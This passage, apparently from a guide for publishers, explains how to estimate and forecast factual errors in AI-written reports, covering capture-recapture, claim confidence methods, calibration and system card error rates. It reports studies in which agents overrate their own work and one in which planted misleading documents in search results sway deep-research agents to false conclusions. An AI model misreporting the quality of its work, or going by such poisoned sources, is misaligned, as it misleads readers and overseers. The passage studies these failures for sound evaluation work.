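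Past studies suggest that two checkers are too few for an accurate estimate. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors no version of the model was accurate enough, and that the estimates were substantially too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also report underestimates. They attribute these to assumptions that software work doesn't fully meet, and propose adjusting the estimates based on experience.

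One such assumption is that every error is equally easy to find. Tierney (1983), in *The hazards of optimal proofreading*, warned that conclusions from a model with a fixed detection rate can be extremely misleading if some misprints are harder to spot than others. Suppose a report has 20 errors. Ten are easy, such as wrong founding dates, and each checker finds 90% of them. Ten are hard, such as figures from a misread table, and each checker finds 10% of those. On average, each checker will find ten errors, 8.2 of which the other will also find. Together they will find 11.8, leaving 8.2, nearly all of them hard. But the formula gives a total of 12.2, which would leave only 0.4. The estimate is too low even though the checkers worked separately, because both tended to miss the hard errors.

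### When both checkers are AI models

Two AI checkers have more in common than two people do. They were often trained on much the same text, and a publisher may also give them the same search tool and instructions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of more accurate models were more alike, so using better models doesn't remove the problem.

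*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) contains data for testing Pólya's formula. The test material was 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Claude reviewed the material in fresh sessions and found 56 of the errors. GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that Claude also found. The formula gives an estimate of about 17 errors missed by both models, but they missed 65.

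The 65 may be somewhat too high. Song matched findings to planted errors automatically, by location and keywords, and didn't check the matches by hand. Many of Claude's reviews were in English while the error descriptions were in Korean, so the program may have missed some matches. But it would have to have missed a lot of them to bring 65 down to 17. Two different models together found 85 errors, while two reviews by Claude found 64. So it's worth using a different model for the second review, but the number of errors both models miss still can't be estimated from the ones they find.

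Adding more models doesn't solve this. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, used four models to search 15,600 company filings for numerical limits in debt agreements, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. Two other models then read a sample of the filings in full, and Gun settled their disagreements. Of the filings where all four models had found no limit, about 5% contained one, or about 1% under a narrower definition. Under the wider definition, none of the four models found the limit in about one in eight of the filings that had one. A more elaborate statistical model, fitted only to the four models' answers, had put the chance of a limit at less than one in 10,000 when all four found none.

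All 16 shared misses in the main sample came from rules that the four models had in common. In five, the program that selected passages never showed the models the relevant clause. In another, all four models found the clause, but it ran across a page break, and a program that checked quotations threw out all four answers. Two AI verifiers that read the same search snippets would likewise miss some of the same errors. The remedy is to have someone check a random sample of the claims that every verifier has cleared.

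### A correction that made things worse

That remedy can also go wrong if the second check uses a different standard. MAM-AI is a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs offline on an Android device. To choose its language model, Ren (2026, *MAM-AI*) gave three models the right guideline passages for 2,989 questions, under three prompts, and checked whether their answers stayed within those passages.

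A detector called Lynx flagged suspicious answers. GPT-5 then reread the flagged ones and kept only those that contradicted the passages or added something unsupported. The share that remained is the categorised rate. To allow for failures that Lynx had missed, GPT-5 also judged 50 unflagged answers for each combination of model and prompt, and Ren scaled the result up to all the unflagged answers. With the longest prompt, the rates were:

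| Model | Categorised rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.97% | 96.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 3.55% | 53.9% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 6.72% | 47.2% |

The correction reversed the ranking. Qwen's combination in the top row had the lowest categorised rate of all nine combinations and the highest corrected rate.

A corrected rate of 96% means that GPT-5 failed about 48 of the 50 answers. Although the sample is small, chance can't explain a result that lopsided, and judging 500 answers would probably have given a similar figure. Ren attributes the high rate to the length of Qwen's answers, which were the longest. GPT-5 counted anything missing from the three passages as unsupported, including sound medical advice. A longer answer is more likely to contain at least one such addition, and one was enough to fail the whole answer.

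Ren therefore relies on the categorised rates. They are better for comparing the models, but 0.97% leaves out every failure that Lynx missed, so it is a minimum, not an estimate of the real rate. Someone with medical training could have read the 48 failed answers and counted how many were actually wrong.

### The order of steps

For a single long report, a publisher could work in this order:

1. Fix the list of claims, and decide what will count as false, before checking anything.
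2. Have a person check every claim that could overturn the main conclusion, and keep those results separate.
3. Run the verifier on all the other claims, have a person look at each flag, and correct the real errors.
4. Have a person check a random sample of the claims that the verifier cleared, by the same standard and without seeing its reasons.
5. Scale up the errors in that sample, add any known errors that nobody has corrected, and work out the interval.

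Leaving step 2 aside, the verifier would flag about 30 claims in the ferry report, and about seven of them would be real errors that the publisher could correct. If a specialist then checked 60 of the 270 cleared claims and found nothing wrong, the publisher could say with 95% confidence that no more than 11 errors remained. If nobody can do step 4, the publisher can use the Rogan-Gladen formula instead. The two-proofreader estimate is best treated as a minimum.

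Some signs show that an estimate should not go into a notice:

- The verifier flags about as many claims as its false alarms alone would produce, so the corrected rate is close to zero or negative.
- Its catch rate and clear rate come from another system's reports, another subject or another unit, such as sentences.
- The interval for *s* + *c* − 1 comes close to zero.
- The two checkers use the same model, search tool or selection of passages.
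- The corrected rate rises with the length of the text while the number of confirmed errors doesn't.
- Changing a few verdicts would change the message. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), changing seven of 600 labels was enough to wipe out one of the differences between two sets of AI answers.

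## Getting a confidence for each claim

Checking a random sample of claims shows roughly how many errors a report has, but not which of the unchecked claims are wrong. To mark or delete doubtful claims, a publisher needs a claim confidence for each one. In the ferry report, this was usually 98% for every claim, except where a verifier gave 20 claims 75% and the other 280 about 99.6%. These confidences can come from asking the model, comparing several versions of its answer, using signals inside the model, or looking at the evidence.

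### Four sources of confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is in each claim. A program splits the report into claims and submits each one, such as "the company runs nine ships", in a fresh query that asks for a rating from 0 to 10. Alternatively, the query can ask "true or false?", and the program reads the probability that the model gives to the word "true". The ferry report would need 300 short queries. Ratings work even with models available only through a closed interface. For this reason, Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, considers methods of this kind the only practical ones for agents that run on such models. When the model's stated confidence is wrong, it is usually too high.

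Sampling assumes that a model's made-up claims vary more between answers than its correct ones. The program has the model answer the original question again, say ten times, and a second model checks whether each new answer supports the claim about nine ships. If six of the ten do, the claim's confidence is 60%. More elaborate versions exist, but *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) found that this simple comparison did as well or better. Sampling is cheap for a paragraph but expensive for a deep research report, since the publisher would pay for ten more reports and then 3,000 comparisons. It also misses mistakes that the model repeats every time, as when all ten answers take the figure of nine ships from the same out-of-date page. And it gives true but minor details low confidence, because most of the other answers will leave them out.

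Signals inside the model take less computation to use. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each. If "nine" got only 40%, with "ten" and "eleven" close behind, the number is worth checking. A program can average these probabilities over a claim with almost no extra computation, provided that the company running the model reveals them. But a token can be improbable just because the sentence could be worded in several ways. And a model that copies a wrong number from a web page may give every digit nearly 100%.

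A *probe* looks deeper, at the model's hidden state, which is a list of numbers that the model computes at each token. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) describes the basic version. If *u* is the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, then

probability of a false answer = σ(w · u), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The probe multiplies each number in *u* by a weight from *w*, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1 that the claim is false. Claim confidence is 1 minus that probability. Running a probe takes very little computation, but it requires access to the model's internals, and the weights have to be learned from examples already labelled true or false. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, found that probes were far better than uncertainty-based methods at spotting invented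 entities in long texts. However, a probe may learn to detect only the kind of error in its examples. Their probes also worked on wrong answers in mathematics, but they might still miss a false causal claim such as "fares rose because fuel prices did", which contains no invented name.

Scoring the evidence means searching for pages about each claim and having a model judge how strongly they support it. This can catch a mistake that the model would repeat in every sample, but it costs the most per claim, at $1.16 with DeepFact's own checker. It typically fails when a relevant page raises the model's confidence without settling the question. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. On factual questions that the model got wrong with and without search, its average confidence was 88% without search, 90% with search, and 95% after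 training to use search. In mathematics, where the tool ran code instead, confidence in wrong answers fell from 97% to 89%. A page about the wrong ferry company can look like support, while a crash is a clear sign that something is wrong with the code. Search was still useful, since it raised accuracy on one set of questions from 16% to as much as 43%.

### Ranking claims and calibrating them

A publisher choosing which claims to mark needs confidences that are higher for true claims than for false ones. If the confidences will be added up, as in "Forecasting the number of errors in the whole report", they need to match the share of claims that are true. Researchers mostly use three measures to evaluate confidences.

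*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, sorts claims into groups with similar confidence and averages the gap in each group, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (claims in group ÷ all claims) × |share true − average confidence|.

The *Brier score* is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (confidence − outcome)².

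Lower scores are better for both. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. Perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

Suppose a model gives 95% confidence to five claims in a report, of which four are true, and 75% to five others, of which one is true. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 and 55 points, so the ECE is their average, 0.35. There are 25 ways to pair a true claim with a false one. The true claim has the higher confidence in 16 pairs, ties in eight and is lower in one. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 20 ÷ 25, or 0.80. The model's confidences rank the claims well but are much too high.

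| Confidences for the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 75%, as given | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| 80% and 20%, after correction | 0 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 50% for every claim | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The correction removes the calibration error and halves the Brier score, but it can't improve the ranking because it keeps the claims in the same order. The last row also has no calibration error, although it doesn't show a reader where to look for errors.

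When most of a report's claims are correct, ECE and Brier scores can look excellent even if the confidences don't help readers find the errors. Giving all 300 ferry claims 98% confidence produces an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.020. The verifier that singled out 20 claims, including five of the six errors, has a Brier score of 0.016, which is hardly different. But its AUROC is 0.89, compared with 0.50 for the uniform scores.

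AUROC also depends on which claims are compared. A model that is more confident about easy subjects than hard ones can score well when claims from many reports are pooled, yet fail to separate true claims from false ones within any single report. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) measured AUROC both across answers and within them. It tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on exercises such as multiplying large matrices, where a program can compute the right value of every entry. For single entries within one answer, many models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.70.

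Token probabilities beat stated confidence on both ranking and calibration. Reasoning, where a model works through a problem before answering, improved accuracy and calibration (ECE) but lowered AUROC, which measures ranking, by about 23%. These figures come from matrix entries rather than facts from sources, so they may not hold for reports. The effect of reasoning is still a concern because deep research agents also work through many steps before they write.

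### Calibration in long factual texts

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared asking and sampling on factual writing. Seven open models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families wrote biographies, answers to LongFact questions, and descriptions of things people had asked chatbots about. GPT-4o split the responses into claims and judged each one against Wikipedia and Google results. The table gives ECE and then AUROC for the smallest Llama model.

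| Method | Biographies | LongFact | Chatbot topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples that support the claim ÷ all samples | 0.10 / 0.83 | 0.09 / 0.77 | 0.11 / 0.82 |
| The same, leaving out samples that don't mention it | 0.37 / 0.64 | 0.13 / 0.59 | 0.22 / 0.65 |
| "True or false?", claim alone | 0.33 / 0.75 | 0.14 / 0.70 | 0.19 / 0.79 |
| "True or false?", with context | 0.36 / 0.75 | 0.12 / 0.74 | 0.13 / 0.84 |
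| Rating from 0 to 10 | 0.27 / 0.71 | 0.04 / 0.67 | 0.05 / 0.80 |
| Weighted average of simple agreement and rating | 0.11 / 0.84 | 0.03 / 0.80 | 0.05 / 0.87 |
| The same, lowered where the two disagree | 0.04 / 0.85 | 0.03 / 0.80 | 0.04 / 0.88 |

Leaving out the samples that don't mention a claim works badly, probably because other samples usually omit an invented detail rather than contradict it. A single chance repetition then gives the detail a confidence of 100%.

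Calibration was worse for single claims than for whole answers. Zhang and colleagues averaged the confidences in each answer and compared the result with the share of its claims that were true. For simple agreement, this lowered the ECE from 0.10 to 0.06 on biographies and from 0.09 to 0.03 on LongFact. Averaging itself explains some of the drop, because overconfidence in one claim cancels underconfidence in another. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) also found single sentences harder to calibrate than whole reports.

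Larger models were better at rating their own claims. On biographies, the ECE for ratings was 0.27 for the Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 0.11 for the one with 70 billion, while the ECE for simple agreement was 0.10 for both. Today's much stronger models may rate themselves better than the table suggests, but assuming so without testing them would be risky.

The last two rows combine the methods. If A is the agreement score, B the rating and α the weight on agreement, the ordinary weighted average is

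C = αA + (1 − α)B.

The adjusted version adds γ(B − A) to the weight α, where γ is a small constant. Multiplying this out gives

C − γ(B − A)²,

so the method simply lowers the average when the two sources disagree. If agreement is 30% and the rating is 90%, equal weights give 60%. With γ at 0.1, the adjustment brings that down to 56.4%. If both scores were 60%, the result would stay at 60%. The adjustment made a large difference to calibration only on biographies. Most of the improvement in ranking came from combining a sampling method with an asking method at all. Two methods of the same kind gained little, since their scores tend to rise and fall together.

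### Agents judging their own work

Agents that carry out long tasks have mostly been too confident. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had three models attempt 100 software repairs. For each attempt, a second agent built on the same model read the code and estimated the chance that the repair worked.

| Model | Average estimate | Repairs that worked | AUROC |
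|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

These are coding tasks, not reports. Each repair also succeeds or fails as a whole, so the estimate is more like a forecast that a report has no errors than a confidence in one claim. Still, the effect of the question's wording might carry over to reports. Telling the agents to look for bugs before estimating reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT's confidence fell about equally for good and bad repairs, so its estimates were no better at ranking good repairs above bad ones.

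Newer models differ in whether they overrate their own work. In *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), agents rebuilt existing programs and scored their own work out of 100. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its work, but Opus 5 mostly underrated its own, partly because its actual score was about 97%, which left almost no room to overrate it.

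In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of success on computer tasks before starting. GLM-5.2 overestimated its chances by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41. Better models seem to be less overconfident, but a gap of 13 points is still too large for a notice based on an expected six errors in 300 claims, a rate of 2%.

### Confidence during research

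*Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (Yuan, Wang and Lei, 2026) comes closest to what a report needs. Its agent prints a confidence score beside the claims in its reports, and updates the score as it searches and reads. On a question about the investor Duan Yongping, the score was 3 after the first search, 8 after the agent had read a page listing Duan's principles, and 7 for the final answer.

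The researchers describe the score as a measure of how well the evidence supports the current conclusion, not as a probability of being right, so an 8 doesn't mean 80%. On a set of research questions, their system had a normalised expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.34, compared with 0.36 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.39 for GPT-4o. This was the lowest of the seven systems tested, but it is still a large error.

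They offer examples for the reports themselves, but these fit the scores only loosely. They call scores above 6 high confidence and illustrate this with Duan's large holding in Apple and Warren Buffett's preference for companies with lasting advantages, such as Coca-Cola. But in the report, the Apple claim has a 6, Buffett's preference a 5 and the Coca-Cola investment a 3. Without a check of how often claims scored 8 are true, and how often claims scored 3 are, a reader can't tell how reliable the scores are.

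*DualStake* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) had a search agent give its confidence twice, once after its last search but before answering, and once after answering. Across eight question sets, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B had an average ECE of 0.56 before answering and 0.63 afterwards. Its confidence was about equally poor at ranking right answers above wrong ones both times, so writing an answer apparently made the model more confident but no better at judging whether it was right.

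They then trained the model to treat both confidences as stakes in a bet. If *q* is how correct the answer is, from 0 to 1, and *c* is the confidence, the reward for each confidence is

(2q − 1) × c,

with *c* limited to the range from 0.1 to 0.9. A right answer earns the stake and a wrong one loses it. Compared with training for correctness alone, this cut the average ECE from 0.52 to 0.18 and raised AUROC from 0.55 to 0.71, while accuracy stayed at about 37%.

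However, the bet doesn't reward a model for stating its true confidence. A model that is 60% likely to be right has an expected reward of 0.2 × c, so it does best by staking 0.9 when an honest answer would be 0.6. Its stake therefore shows whether an answer is more likely right than wrong, but not how likely it is to be right. "Training and scoring models on the warnings they give" covers rewards that avoid this problem. The experiments also used small models and short answers, so they don't show how well the method would work on the claims in a long report.

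### Recalibration on checked claims

A publisher can often correct confidences that rank claims well but are too high. Someone first checks a set of claims that the model gave confidences for. The publisher then fits a rule that converts each confidence into the share of claims at that confidence that were true, and applies the rule to new claims.

Two common rules work on the log-odds of a confidence *p*, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). *Temperature scaling* divides the log-odds by a constant, while *Platt scaling* multiplies them by one constant and adds another. In the ten-claim example, a temperature of 2 turns 95% into 81%, which is about right, but it turns 75% into 63%, when the true share is 20%. No temperature would fix this, because dividing the log-odds can't move a confidence from above 50% to below it. With Platt scaling, multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 and subtracting 3.04 turns 95% into 80%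 and 75% into 20%. In practice, ten claims would be far too few to fit either rule.

A third rule, *binning*, replaces each claim's confidence with the share of checked claims with similar confidence that were true. In the tests by Amit and colleagues, it gave the lowest ECE but made the ranking worse, because claims with slightly different confidences can end up with the same one.

Recalibration can't add information that the original scores lack. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to GPT's estimates and reduced the ECE to 0.01. But those estimates had an AUROC of only 0.58, so the recalibrated scores must have been close to the average of 35% for nearly every repair. Such scores would help predict how many of 100 repairs work, but they would be almost no help in choosing which ones to inspect.

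A rule can also fail on a new subject, because it is fitted to the model's errors on the old one. The small Llama model's ratings had an ECE of 0.27 on biographies and 0.04 on LongFact. If most of the error on biographies was overconfidence, a rule fitted to them would lower confidences by about 27 points and leave the LongFact ratings more than 20 points too low.

Results after recalibration vary just as widely, so a publisher can't judge a method by its results on one set of questions. With temperature scaling, Xu and colleagues got an ECE of 0.02 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, but 0.40 on MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps. The model got only 11% of the MuSiQue questions right, but its scaled confidence seems to have stayed near 50%, because temperature scaling can't bring a score from above 50% to below it. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable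 Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.01 for Platt scaling on TriviaQA, but 0.36 on TruthfulQA, which is about common misconceptions.

Recalibration is also harder when reports are accurate, because it relies on examples of false claims. Among 1,000 claims that the ferry verifier puts at 99.6%, only about four will be false. That is too few to show whether the figure should be 99% or 99.9%, yet over 280 claims, 99% would mean about three errors and 99.9% almost none.

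The doubtful claims are easier to test. If a specialist checks the 20 marked claims and finds 15 true, the result fits the stated 75% confidence, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 51% to 91%. To narrow it, the publisher would have to pool marked claims from several reports by the same system on similar subjects. The publisher would also have to repeat the check when the subject or the model changes.

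## Forecasting the number of errors in the whole report

A publisher that has a confidence for each claim can forecast the number of errors in a report by adding up each claim's probability of being wrong. A claim at 97% confidence adds 0.03 to the expected number of errors. Forecasting how far the actual number will differ from the expected number is much harder, because that depends on whether errors occur singly or in clusters.

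### Adding up the doubts

If c₁ to c₃₀₀ are the confidences of the 300 ferry claims, then

expected error count = (1 − c₁) + (1 − c₂) + ... + (1 − c₃₀₀).

This follows because the error count is the sum of 300 numbers, one for each claim, that are 1 if the claim is false and 0 if it is true. Each number averages 1 − c, and the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages, even if the errors aren't independent. For example, ten claims from the same web page, each 90% likely to be true, contribute one expected error in total, whether they go wrong independently or all ten are false one time in ten and none is false otherwise.

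Suppose a finer method than before sorts the ferry claims into three groups:

| Claims | Confidence | Expected errors | Chance that none is false, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 99.5% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 80 | 97% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 20 | 85% | 3.0 | 4% |
| All 300 | 97.9% on average | 6.4 | 0.1% |

If the errors are independent, the variance of the count is the sum of c × (1 − c) over all the claims. That comes to 5.9, so the standard deviation is about 2.4. The chance of three to ten errors is 91%, and a publisher could put that range in a notice.

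The 20 weakest claims make up a fifteenth of the report but account for nearly half of its expected errors, so a specialist with little time should start with them. Correcting all 20 would still leave 3.4 expected errors among the other 280 claims, and a 97% chance that at least one of those claims is false. Even among the 200 strongest claims, there is a 63% chance that at least one is false.

The accuracy of the forecast depends on the accuracy of the confidences. If some are too high and others too low, the mistakes largely cancel out, but consistent overconfidence adds up across claims. If every confidence in a 300-claim report is one percentage point too high, the report will contain three more errors than forecast. In the comparison of methods on LongFact questions, the best ones had an expected calibration error of 0.03. That is a good score, but if all of it were overconfidence, a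 300-claim report would contain nine more errors than forecast.

A publisher can correct for this with past reports. If the sums for ten earlier reports came to 60 expected errors in total and checkers found 90 errors, the publisher should multiply the next sum by about 1.5. This correction needs only the totals, so it works even when nobody knows which group of claims is overconfident.

### When errors come in clusters

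Suppose an AI system writes two kinds of report that look alike. The error rate is 0.1% in 60% of its reports and 4.85% in the other 40%, so the average is still 2%. Within each kind, the errors are independent. The table compares 300-claim reports from this system with reports in which every claim has the same 2% chance of being false.

| | 2% for every claim | Two kinds of report |
|---|---|---|
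| Average error count | 6 | 6 |
| Standard deviation | 2.4 | 7.4 |
| Chance of no errors | 0.2% | 44% |
| Chance of three to ten errors | 90% | 6% |
| Chance of more than ten | 4% | 35% |

Six is the correct average in both columns, but the second system hardly ever writes a report with about six errors. Its good reports average 0.3 errors and its bad ones nearly 15. For this system, a notice of "three to ten errors" would be wrong 94% of the time. To be right 90% of the time with a range that starts at zero, the publisher would have to write "none to 17".

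It takes surprisingly little dependence to do this. If *n* claims each have a chance *p* of being false, and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, then

variance of the error count = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ].

With 300 claims, a correlation of 0.01 makes the bracket almost 4, which doubles the standard deviation. The correlation in the system with two kinds of report is only about 0.03. Correlations this small are hard to notice when comparing two claims, but 300 claims make 44,850 pairs. Assuming independence can therefore be reasonable for any two claims and still greatly understate the standard deviation of the number of errors in the whole report.

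Clustering also makes spot checks more informative. Suppose someone picks one ferry claim at random and it is false. If errors are independent, the expected total rises from six to seven. With two kinds of report, the false claim is 97% likely to have come from the bad kind, so the expected total rises to about 15. Finding no errors is also more informative. If 60 random claims all turn out to be true, the expected number of errors in the other 240 is 4.8 if errors are independent, but about 0.6 with two kinds of report. A publisher that finds one error in a spot check should keep looking before it sends the report out.

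### Shared sources, reused mistakes and hard subjects

The most obvious cause of error clusters is a shared source. Suppose the 300 ferry claims came from ten sources, 30 from each, and each source had a 2% chance of being wrong throughout. The expected number of errors would still be six. But the report would in effect contain ten independent claims, so the chance of no errors would be 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. In the other 18% of cases, it would contain at least 30 errors.

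A mistake can also spread inside the report. If an agent reads a passenger table in thousands when it is in hundreds, every market share that compares those figures with another company's will be wrong, even if the agent does all the later arithmetic correctly. These errors can appear several chapters apart, so a checker who samples one chapter may miss the connection.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, measured how much a single misleading document can influence a deep research agent. For each of 100 research tasks, they devised a false conclusion and had a model write documents supporting it, in the style of papers, news articles, blogs or posts. They kept only documents that five AI models with web search all recognised as misleading. They then inserted these documents into the search results of two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running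 on three different models.

Without the documents, none of the reports endorsed the false conclusion. With one document, an average of 54.7% did. The share rose to 61% with three documents and no further with four or five. Google's Gemini Deep Research, which received the documents as files while it searched the web as usual, endorsed the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three.

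For forecasting, the jump caused by one document matters more than the exact percentage. An agent can answer the same question twice and reach opposite conclusions because one search returned an extra page. Any claims that rest on the conclusion will then all be true or all be false. Zhu and colleagues counted only whether each report endorsed the false conclusion, so their figures don't give the correlation between claims. They also designed the documents to persuade, so the 54.7% figure doesn't show how often ordinary reports reach false conclusions.

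The agents adopted the false conclusion in 85.5% of reports when the documents arrived just before the agent wrote its report, compared with 44.2% when they arrived during the research and 40.5% when they arrived before it began. Further research probably gave the agents a chance to find better evidence, though they didn't always take it. In some of WebThinker's runs, the agent found misleading evidence early and reused it in the report. A publisher that has time to check only a few sources should probably include the ones the agent found last.

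Checking the finished report only partly protected DeerFlow against misleading documents. Without any defence, it adopted the false conclusion in 60% to 76% of reports, depending on the model. Telling it from the start to verify its evidence reduced this to between 37% and 57%, and having a second agent check the finished report claim by claim reduced it to between 20% and 58%. Using both gave 15% to 62%, and with the weakest model the combination did worse than either defence alone. The second agent searched the same pool of pages as the first, so it could find the misleading documents again and accept them. A verifier that shares its sources with the writer may therefore give high confidence to a whole cluster of false claims, and the sum of its doubts will then underestimate the number of errors.

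A hard subject makes errors cluster even when no claim affects another. In 2023, for example, ChatGPT's biographies were far less accurate for obscure people than for famous ones. Someone who forecast the same error rate for every biography would have found far more very good and very bad ones than expected. This dependence shrinks when the forecaster accounts for the subject. If the publisher in the earlier example could tell the two kinds of report apart, it could forecast 0.3 errors for one kind and 15 for the other, and treat the errors within each report as independent.

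Shared sources need a different remedy, because the confidences can be correct and the errors still cluster. A publisher can handle them with a simulation:

1. For each source, draw at random whether it is reliable.
2. For each claim, draw whether it is true, given the state of its source.
3. Count the false claims.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and find the range that contains 90% of the counts.

Suppose that 40 of the 80 ferry claims with 97% confidence come from one trade magazine. The magazine has a 5% chance of being unreliable, in which case 60% of those claims are false. Otherwise, all 40 are true. Each claim still has a 3% chance of being false (5% of 60%), so the confidences and the expected count of 6.4 errors don't change.

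The report will contain about five errors if the magazine is reliable, which is 95% likely, and about 29 if it isn't, so the expected count of 6.4 now describes neither case. The standard deviation rises from 2.4 to 5.7, although the chance of no errors stays below half a per cent. In a notice, the publisher should give the usual count of about five and name the magazine as the main risk. The weak point of this method is the 5% chance that the magazine is unreliable. That figure should come from a record of how often checkers have found the magazine wrong, and many publishers won't have one.

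### Reading developers' error rates

A publisher without its own records may use the error rates in system cards, the documents where developers describe a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives one error rate for claims and another for whole responses. OpenAI collected responses to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing on, and used a model with web access to check them for factual errors.

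The fourth column of the table is calculated from OpenAI's figures, and the other columns are as OpenAI published them. For gpt-5-thinking, 7.2 correct claims at 95.5% accuracy make about 7.5 claims in total, and 1 − 0.955⁷·⁵ is about 29%.

| Model | Claims with an error | Correct claims per response | Responses with any error, if errors were independent | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
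| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 7.2 | 29% | 4.8% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 5.9 | 48% | 11.6% |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 7.7 | 70% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 6.8 | 66% | 20.6% |

OpenAI counted both minor and major errors in gpt-5-thinking's 4.5% error rate for claims, but only major errors in its 4.8% rate for responses. A response whose only error is a slightly wrong date adds to the first rate and not the second. If errors were independent, 29% of responses would contain at least one, but the gap between 29% and 4.8% doesn't show that errors cluster heavily, because the 4.8% leaves out responses with only minor errors.

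Severity could explain the whole gap, because if errors were independent and about one in seven were major, 4.8% of responses would have a major error. Clustering alone could explain it only if it were extreme. The average response has about 0.34 errors, so if every error were major and all of them fell in 4.8% of responses, those responses would average about seven errors each, nearly as many as the average response has claims. That is hard to believe, so severity must account for much of the gap. Clustering may account for some of the rest, but we can't tell how much from these figures. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the share of responses with any error, for comparison with the 29%.

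The table has two further limitations. Responses vary in length, which would lower the 29% slightly even if errors were independent. The grading model also agreed with human checkers on only 75% of claims. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the model tended to be better than the people at catching errors, but a 25% disagreement rate is still large compared with the 4.5% rate being measured.

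The test behind later figures seems to have changed. According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI found errors in 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims and a major error in 5.8% of its responses. For GPT-5 Thinking, Aigazine gives 1.1% and 7.3%, but OpenAI had published 4.5% and 4.8% four months earlier. OpenAI notes that it compares against the latest versions of earlier models, but an update to the model is unlikely to have cut the error rate for claims by about three quarters while raising the rate for responses by about half.

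Every response with a major error contains at least one wrong claim, so 100 GPT-5.2 responses must have contained at least 5.8 wrong claims on average. With 0.8% of claims wrong, the 100 responses must have contained at least 725 claims, or about seven each, even if every error was major and no response had two. If only one error in seven was major, as in the calculation for gpt-5-thinking, the responses must have averaged about 50 claims. The later test therefore probably used longer responses, or its grader called more errors major.

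OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5.2 as on par with its predecessors or slightly better, a much smaller improvement than the more than fivefold one that comparing 4.5% with 0.8% would suggest. It also puts the error rate with browsing below 1% in each of five areas, including financial and legal questions. That is a good result for a chat answer, but a 300-claim report with an error rate of 1% would still have three errors on average.

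OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. The test measures how often the new model makes any error in its response and how often it repeats the reported one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the reported ones. OpenAI expects error rates on these conversations to be much higher than in ordinary use and warns against reading them as production rates. If some of the reported errors were Sol's, the comparison would also be slightly biased against Sol, because the test conversations would have been chosen partly for its errors.

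The user-reported cases are also the only hallucination test listed in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). Such a test is a sensible way to check whether a new model has fixed old mistakes, but it can't supply the 2% in a forecast. Before using any rate from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which came out on 17 November, a publisher should check whether the prompts were ordinary and whether minor errors count. Even then, a rate for chat answers with seven or eight claims may not hold for a report with 300.

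### Testing the forecasts

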